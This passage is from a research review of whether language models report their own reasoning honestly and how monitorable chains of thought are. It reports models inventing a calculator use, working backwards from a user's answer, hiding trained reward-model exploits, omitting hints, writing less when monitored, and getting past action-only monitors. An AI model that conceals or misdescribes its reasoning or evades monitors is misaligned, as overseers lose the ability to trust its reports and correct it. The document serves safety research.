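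The adapter clearly gives access to something the biased model had learned to hide, but this is probably knowledge stored in the weights rather than a record of what happened in one run. The reviewer could often list its biases in an empty conversation, so it could look for them in a reply as a well-informed outsider would. The ordinary Llama is a weak comparison because it had neither this knowledge nor the reviewer's training. A better test would give the reviewer a mix of replies in which the bias caused the mention of populations and replies in which a person had mentioned them for an unrelated reason.

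Training the reviewer on some kinds of misbehaviour carried over well to most new kinds, but its biggest failure was on invented statistics, which it detected very badly unless its training had included them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that detecting them requires distinguishing what the model made up from what it remembered, and that the model may not represent an invented figure as false. If so, the reviewer fails because it lacks access to information about how the model produced the figure. It can check for flattery by reading the reply, but it needs that information to know whether a number came from memory.

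*Split Personality Training* also complicates the connection between honesty and shared mechanisms. Its reporting weights are separate by design, yet its reports can be accurate because the reviewer still uses the main model's weights and states. An accurate report requires information from the task computation, but a largely separate reporting process could produce one if it receives that information.

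### Putting learned behaviour into words

A model might also fail to report a disposition because it cannot describe it, even if it tends to answer honestly. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B to have known behaviours, such as playing down fire risks or introducing errors when fixing spelling. They then trained a single adapter so that adding it to any of these copies would make the copy describe its learned behaviour.

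The adapter also worked on models unlike those it was trained on. On a benchmark of 56 models with concerning behaviours they had learned not to admit, an AI investigator using the adapter identified the behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 53% using the next best tool. These reports are harder to fake than a yes-or-no confession because the model must name the specific behaviour. They could still come from a self-description stored during fine-tuning, an explanation that *Can LLMs Introspect?* raises for other trained self-reports.

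The adapter revealed individual behaviours more easily than the reason for them. A model trained to exploit 52 reward-model biases described 16 with the adapter and 2 without it, but its descriptions never mentioned trying to get high scores from a reward model. The adapter was also weaker on behaviour already present in the model it was trained on. For two such behaviours, it produced a correct description only 8% and 10% of the time, compared with 22% and 26% when researchers added the same behaviours later. This limits its use for auditing ordinary models, whose most important dispositions may have been there from the start.

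### An experiment to connect the two questions

None of these honesty studies measured whether the circuits for doing a task overlap with those for reporting on it. They show that training changed what models said, so any conclusion about shared mechanisms is an inference. Nor did the work on attribution similarity by Atkinson and colleagues test whether a model with high similarity gains more from honesty training. The two could be combined:

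1. Use choices alone to give copies of Qwen3-14B new preferences. In half of the copies, train only the early layers, which previously led to accurate reports. In the other half, train only the later layers, which led to reports with no accuracy or worse. Measure attribution similarity to confirm that the two groups differ.
2. Train every copy to make and then admit factual errors, without mentioning preferences. Give a comparison group the same conversations with the admissions shuffled, so that it receives the same amount of fine-tuning.
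3. Ask each copy how much weight it gives each attribute, once plainly and once with an instruction to conceal the truth.
4. Measure its choices again, so that a forgotten preference doesn't count as a dishonest report.

If honesty training provides willingness but not access, the results should look like this:

| Where the preference is stored | Asked plainly | Told to conceal |
|---|---|---|
| Early layers | Accurate before and after honesty training | Inaccurate before, accurate after |
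| Later layers | Inaccurate before and after | The model stops concealing, but the weights it reports are still wrong |

An improvement in the bottom left cell would be the most surprising result, because those copies would have gained access from training that included no questions about their preferences. Researchers could then check whether attribution similarity had also risen and whether changing one stored weight now changed the report. A finer test would use copies whose reports are moderately accurate at the start. If shared mechanisms help honesty training generalize, the copies with higher attribution similarity before training should improve more under the instruction to conceal, even when their initial reports were equally accurate.

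## Detecting reasoning that differs from the model's account

Honesty training can improve a model's reports about its internal processes only if someone can tell when those reports are wrong. The chain of thought is one of the main places to look for errors, because it may be both an account of the reasoning and part of it.

### How written reasoning differs from a later explanation

A chain of thought can affect the answer that follows it, unlike an explanation written afterward. Suppose a model multiplies 37 by 24 by writing 740, then 148, then 888. If it reads the first two numbers through attention and adds them, they are part of the task computation. If it had worked out 888 before writing anything, the same steps are a by-product. They could also be both, if the model had estimated at the start that the answer was near 900 and needed the written steps only for the exact digits.

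*Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes two paths from a prompt to an answer, one that runs through the written reasoning and one that bypasses it. It defines three properties that researchers can test:

- Sufficiency: knowing the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the answer.
- Completeness: the reasoning captures everything in the prompt that matters to the answer.
- Necessity: changing the reasoning changes the answer.

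Written steps can be sufficient to predict a model's answer without being necessary to produce it. For example, the steps 740 and 148 predict 888 perfectly even if the model never used them. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well, but also that models can keep writing long after they have settled on an answer.

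### Calculating, inventing and working backwards

Lindsey and colleagues used attribution graphs to compare three chains of thought by Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph showed that it took the square root of 64, as it had claimed in its chain of thought.

The other two problems required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. In one case it wrote that it had used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph showed no calculation behind the number it gave. Lindsey and colleagues call this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. They can't rule out a hidden influence on the guess. For example, the model may have learned that cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

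In the remaining case, the user claimed to have worked out by hand that the answer was 4. The model had to multiply the cosine by 5 to get its answer, and the graph showed it working backwards. It took the 4 from the user's message, anticipated the multiplication by 5, and divided 4 by 5 to get 0.8, which it wrote as the cosine. Suppressing the features for 4, for 5 or for dividing by 5 moved the model away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the user's suggestion, the model's reasoning consistently led to the new number. In the square root problem, the model always got 8 for the root of 64, whatever the user suggested.

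With the angle in radians, the true cosine is about 0.755, so 0.8 could be taken for a rounded result. Someone who checked the arithmetic would find at most a small error and no sign that the number came from the user.

The written 0.8 may well have influenced the final answer, since multiplying it by 5 gives 4. If so, the step was part of the task computation but also misdescribed that computation, because the text presented a number derived from the answer as a step towards the answer. Lindsey and colleagues traced where the 0.8 came from, but they would need to test the final 4 to show whether it depended on the 0.8 or directly on the user's suggestion.

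The researchers chose these prompts with a clear guess about what they would find, and an auditor without a specific suspicion would find this harder. The graphs also don't show why the model attended to the user's answer, because the method doesn't trace how attention patterns form.

### Four kinds of test

| Method | Input | Output | Main failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint test | A question with and without a planted hint, and the written reasoning | Whether the reasoning acknowledges a hint that changed the answer | Covers only planted causes, and depends on what counts as acknowledgement |
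| Editing or patching the reasoning | The written steps, or the internal states that accompany them | How much the answer depends on them | An answer can depend on a step that misdescribes its own origin |
| Decoder | An activation from the run | A description in English | A false description can still earn a high score |
| Mechanism overlap | The model's weights, with prompts for both the task and the report | How far the same components matter to both | Misses many accurate reporters and can't identify which statement is wrong |

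A test of mechanism overlap, such as the attribution similarity that Atkinson and colleagues measured for learned preferences, doesn't require anyone to read the model's report, so the report's persuasiveness can't skew the result. But the test assesses a kind of report rather than a single chain of thought, so it can't replace the other methods for finding out what happened in one run.

### Hint tests on reasoning models

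Hint tests are popular because they need no access to a model's internals. Researchers ask a question, repeat it with a hint pointing to a wrong option, and keep the cases where the model switches to that option. Eftekharizadeh applied the same idea in a cue experiment on explanations written after the answer.

*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints in 25% of its chains of thought, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. When reinforcement learning led models to exploit hints more, they mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

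Young ran a similar test on 12 open reasoning models with 498 questions, and the models switched to the hinted option 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint, which gave

acknowledgement rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all influenced answers

The overall rate was 69.7%, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size explained little of the difference. Young also used another classifier, which accepted any matching phrase, such as a reference to what the professor believes, and sent only the remaining cases to a panel of three models.

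| Hint | Rate with Claude Sonnet 4 | Rate with phrase matching first |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| The question's metadata contains this answer | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

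The professor's opinion has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. Models apparently often mention the professor without presenting the opinion as a reason for their answer. A mention is therefore weak evidence that the account is accurate, since a model can cite the professor, argue for the option on other grounds and imply that the professor merely agrees.

Absolute rates are also hard to compare between studies. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in Young's test and 39% in the earlier one. Young attributes the difference to more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition of acknowledgement. The hint may not cause every switch in answer, because any change to a prompt can push an uncertain model towards another option.

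Young also used keywords to count acknowledgements, and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and zero. Young interprets the gap as suppression. But the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply would normally leave out how the model had arrived at it.

### Whether leaving something out makes an account wrong

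Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that hint tests confuse unfaithful reasoning with incomplete reasoning. A model's computation is spread over many components, and any short description of it has to leave things out. If a model omits a hint only because it is selecting what to write, it should mention the hint in some other attempts at the same question. They therefore estimated the chance that at least one of k attempts mentions it:

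faithful@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here n is the number of attempts that switched to the hinted answer, c is the number of those that mentioned the hint, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. When the hint was a professor's opinion, Gemma 3 4B reached nearly 0.9 with 16 attempts, while two Llama models stayed below 0.5. For hints in metadata or visual markers, extra attempts made little difference.

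The Gemma result is only partly reassuring, because it could occur even if most chains of thought didn't mention the hint. If each attempt had a 13% chance of mentioning it, 16 attempts would include at least one mention about 89% of the time (1 − 0.87¹⁶ ≈ 0.89), but someone reading a single chain of thought would usually find none.

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) take the opposing position that written reasoning is neither necessary nor sufficient for trustworthy interpretability. The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Barez and colleagues still recommend using chains of thought for monitoring, provided that people verify them, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all chains of thought are faithful. In practice, it matters which influence the model left out. A model can reasonably omit one of many minor influences to keep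 its account short, but in a hint test the omitted influence is the one that changed the answer.

Another behavioural test checks whether the reasoning changes when the answer does. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases where a model gave opposite answers to the same item under different prompts. Chains of reasoning that led to opposite answers were 96% as similar to each other as chains that led to the same answer. GPT-4o was the only model whose reasoning became significantly less similar. It cited specific facts in one condition and admitted uncertainty in the other. High similarity suggests that the written reasoning may not determine the answer, but it isn't conclusive, because changing one word can reverse an argument.

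### Whether the written steps drive the answer

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by altering that reasoning. Zaman and Srivastava took chains of thought that did not mention a hint and replaced them with three dots. This changed more than 20% of the answers in many settings, and 60% in one. They also found that a hint could influence the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it. For example, a professor's opinion might lead a model to write arguments for the suggested option, and those arguments might then lead it to choose that option. A monitor would see the reasoning that affected the answer, but not why the model had argued for that option.

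If the answer stays the same when the written reasoning is removed, the result is also ambiguous. The model may never have used that text, or it may have used it originally and found the answer another way once it was missing.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, looked for the internal states involved. They had Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, solve simple word problems with and without written reasoning. They then took the outputs of attention heads at each token of the reasoning and inserted them into the run without reasoning, just after the words "The answer is". One of their measures was

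recovery = (M_patched − M_direct) / (M_reasoning − M_direct)

where M is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of the strongest alternative. If M was −1 for a direct answer and 3 after reasoning, a patch that raised it from −1 to 1 would have a recovery of 0.5.

Patching single heads had no meaningful effect, but patching a selected set of heads together moved the output towards the one that followed reasoning. Random activations didn't do this. Activations from a different problem had a weaker but still meaningful effect, so part of the effect must be general, such as preparing the model to produce a number. Only the additional effect of using activations from the same problem can come from that problem's steps.

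The two runs also had different worked examples in their prompts, so the inserted states could reflect the examples as well as the reasoning. Even without this problem, the method would show only that states formed during the reasoning help produce the answer. Showing that the words describe what those states do would require a further test, such as changing a state that represents one written step.

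### Translating activations into English

Decoders try to bypass the model's own account by turning its activations into text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues at Anthropic introduced natural language autoencoders for this purpose in 2026. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* sets out how they work, using two modified copies of the model under study:

1. The verbalizer receives an activation h in place of the vector that normally represents a word, and writes a description of it in four or five short fragments.
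2. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces a vector ĥ.
3. Training brings ĥ as close to h as possible, and rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that make this easier.

The usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation. A score of 0 is no better than always guessing the average, and 1 is perfect recovery. Three Claude models scored between about 0.6 and 0.8.

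The score alone wouldn't keep the descriptions readable, so both copies first learn from summaries Claude wrote of the text before each activation. A penalty then keeps the verbalizer close to that style.

In one case, researchers rigged a tool, and a model ignored the tool's output and repeated its earlier answer. According to the decoder's description, the model did this because it had a stored answer, and attribution graphs confirmed that explanation. In another case, the decoder's description of a planned rhyme mentioned "rabbit". Researchers changed the word to "mouse", reconstructed activations from both versions of the description, and added the difference to the model's state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" about half the time.

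The critique's main objection is that a description can identify an activation without explaining what it does. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "comparing prices" whenever a model chose the first hotel on a list. If it did so consistently, the reconstructor could learn to recover the activation from this wrong description, and training would reward both the verbalizer and the reconstructor. A penalty for unusual writing wouldn't help, because "comparing prices" is normal English.

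This problem also affects descriptions of a model as believing it is being tested. Making a prompt more realistic changed how often these descriptions appeared. This would happen if the descriptions were right, but also if the model only represented that the prompt looked artificial.

The objection applies most strongly to relying on the reconstruction score. In the tool case, attribution graphs provided separate evidence, and in the rhyming case the intervention showed that the information affected the output. Anthropic recommends reading the descriptions for general themes and confirming them by other methods. This is probably the right use for now, since a decoder can suggest a hidden cause that nobody thought to plant, and an intervention can then test it. Failing to find a cause is weaker evidence, because each decoder covers only one layer, about two thirds of the way through the network.

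### Reasoning without written steps

The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) defines monitorability as the degree to which people can tell from the available evidence what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) called monitoring of written reasoning promising but possibly fragile, and asked developers to consider how their decisions would affect it. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* still found that frontier models had little control over what they wrote in their reasoning.

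The outlook had worsened by December. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) concludes that several properties that make models monitorable are weakening. Its technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

The clearest change is that models can solve longer problems without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news account of AISI's results, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models tested earlier was about 6 minutes.

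AISI found that recent models are also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they still struggle to do this over tens of thousands of words. Because the models were explicitly instructed, the result doesn't show how often they do this in ordinary use. In simulated tests, recent models were also more likely than earlier ones to get past monitors that saw only their actions.

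According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), models can do more without written reasoning if initial training makes them better at predicting text or if their architecture is changed in certain ways. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can give them more control over what that reasoning contains. The researchers call both abilities imperfect proxies for monitorability but expect models to become harder to monitor as they become more intelligent.

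draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence that better text prediction goes with stronger silent reasoning. The post also cites press reports that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, a design that runs activations through the same layers repeatedly and so allows more steps between written words. Researchers were already arguing in September about how little of Astra's reasoning was visible. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, points out that OpenAI's chief scientist had co-written the 2025 paper that asked developers to report such changes.

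One of the best reasons to trust a model's written reasoning is that the model can't do the task without it. This reason is weaker when the model can solve problems without writing out steps. If it can do so for a problem that takes a person 40 minutes, its written steps on easier problems might all be by-products that don't contribute to the answer. But the model may still use the steps when it writes them, even when it doesn't need them.

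Developers may also be able to offset part of the trend. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) describes training that rewards reasoning for being informative about the model's output. This training improved monitorability in three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, and helped monitors predict unsafe replies from ordinary models. But this kind of reward favours sufficiency, so more informative reasoning could still misdescribe where its steps come from. Claude's invented 0.8, for example, would do well by that standard because it predicts the final 4 exactly.

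AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially when misbehaviour is hard to hide or requires long reasoning. But it sees no sign that the trends will reverse on their own.

### When a wrong account is deceptive

A model may give a wrong account of its reasoning because it lacks access to that reasoning, lacks the words to describe it, or is concealing it. If a model chose a hotel because of its position on a list but cited its price, researchers could try to distinguish between these causes as follows.

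| Test | Missing access | Lack of words | Concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Have the model pick the cause from a list | No better than guessing | Accuracy improves | Still wrong while it has a reason to hide the cause |
| Remove the reason to hide the cause | No improvement | No improvement | Accuracy improves |
| Change the information about position and look for effects where the model forms its report | No effect | An effect that the model can't express | An effect, but the model still names price |

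These are expected patterns, and real cases may mix them. The tests also need matched runs in which position had no influence, because research on confessions shows that a model can learn to admit things that aren't true. An internal effect alone doesn't prove concealment, since the information might influence the wording of a report even if the model can't give it as an answer.

By this standard, the cosine example is weak evidence of deception. The claim about a calculator was false, but nothing suggests that the model knew how it had found the number and hid this. When the model worked backwards, the user's answer of 4 clearly influenced its reasoning, but the graph doesn't show whether the model could have reported this if asked.

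There was more reason to suspect concealment in another model that Lindsey and colleagues examined. Marks and colleagues had trained it to exploit some supposed biases in reward models and had penalised it for mentioning them. The model also exploited biases that were described in its training data but that it had never been trained to act on, such as a preference for poems followed by a verse about the poem. One feature representing these biases was active in all 100 short conversations the researchers tried, but in only one of the same texts without the conversation format. After the model had written a poem, suppressing the bias-related features reduced the probability of an extra verse from about 48% to 12%.

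The hidden goal affected the model's behaviour. The published graphs trace its biased replies rather than its answers to questions about its motives, so they don't show whether the same features were active and overridden when it denied having the goal. The best evidence that the model was concealing something is that its training had penalised disclosure.

Young's comparison of reasoning with final answers includes cases where a model mentions a professor's opinion in its reasoning but not in its answer. The model has the information and can put it into words, so the omission must have another cause. Researchers could ask the model directly whether the opinion influenced it, because a denial would be much better evidence of concealment than an omission from a short reply.

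Concealment should also depend on whether the model expects its writing to be read. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning when told that a monitor was present. This shows that observation affects how much the agents write, but not that it leads them to write anything false. A fair comparison would also need a condition in which the model believes nobody is watching, which is becoming hard to create. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.
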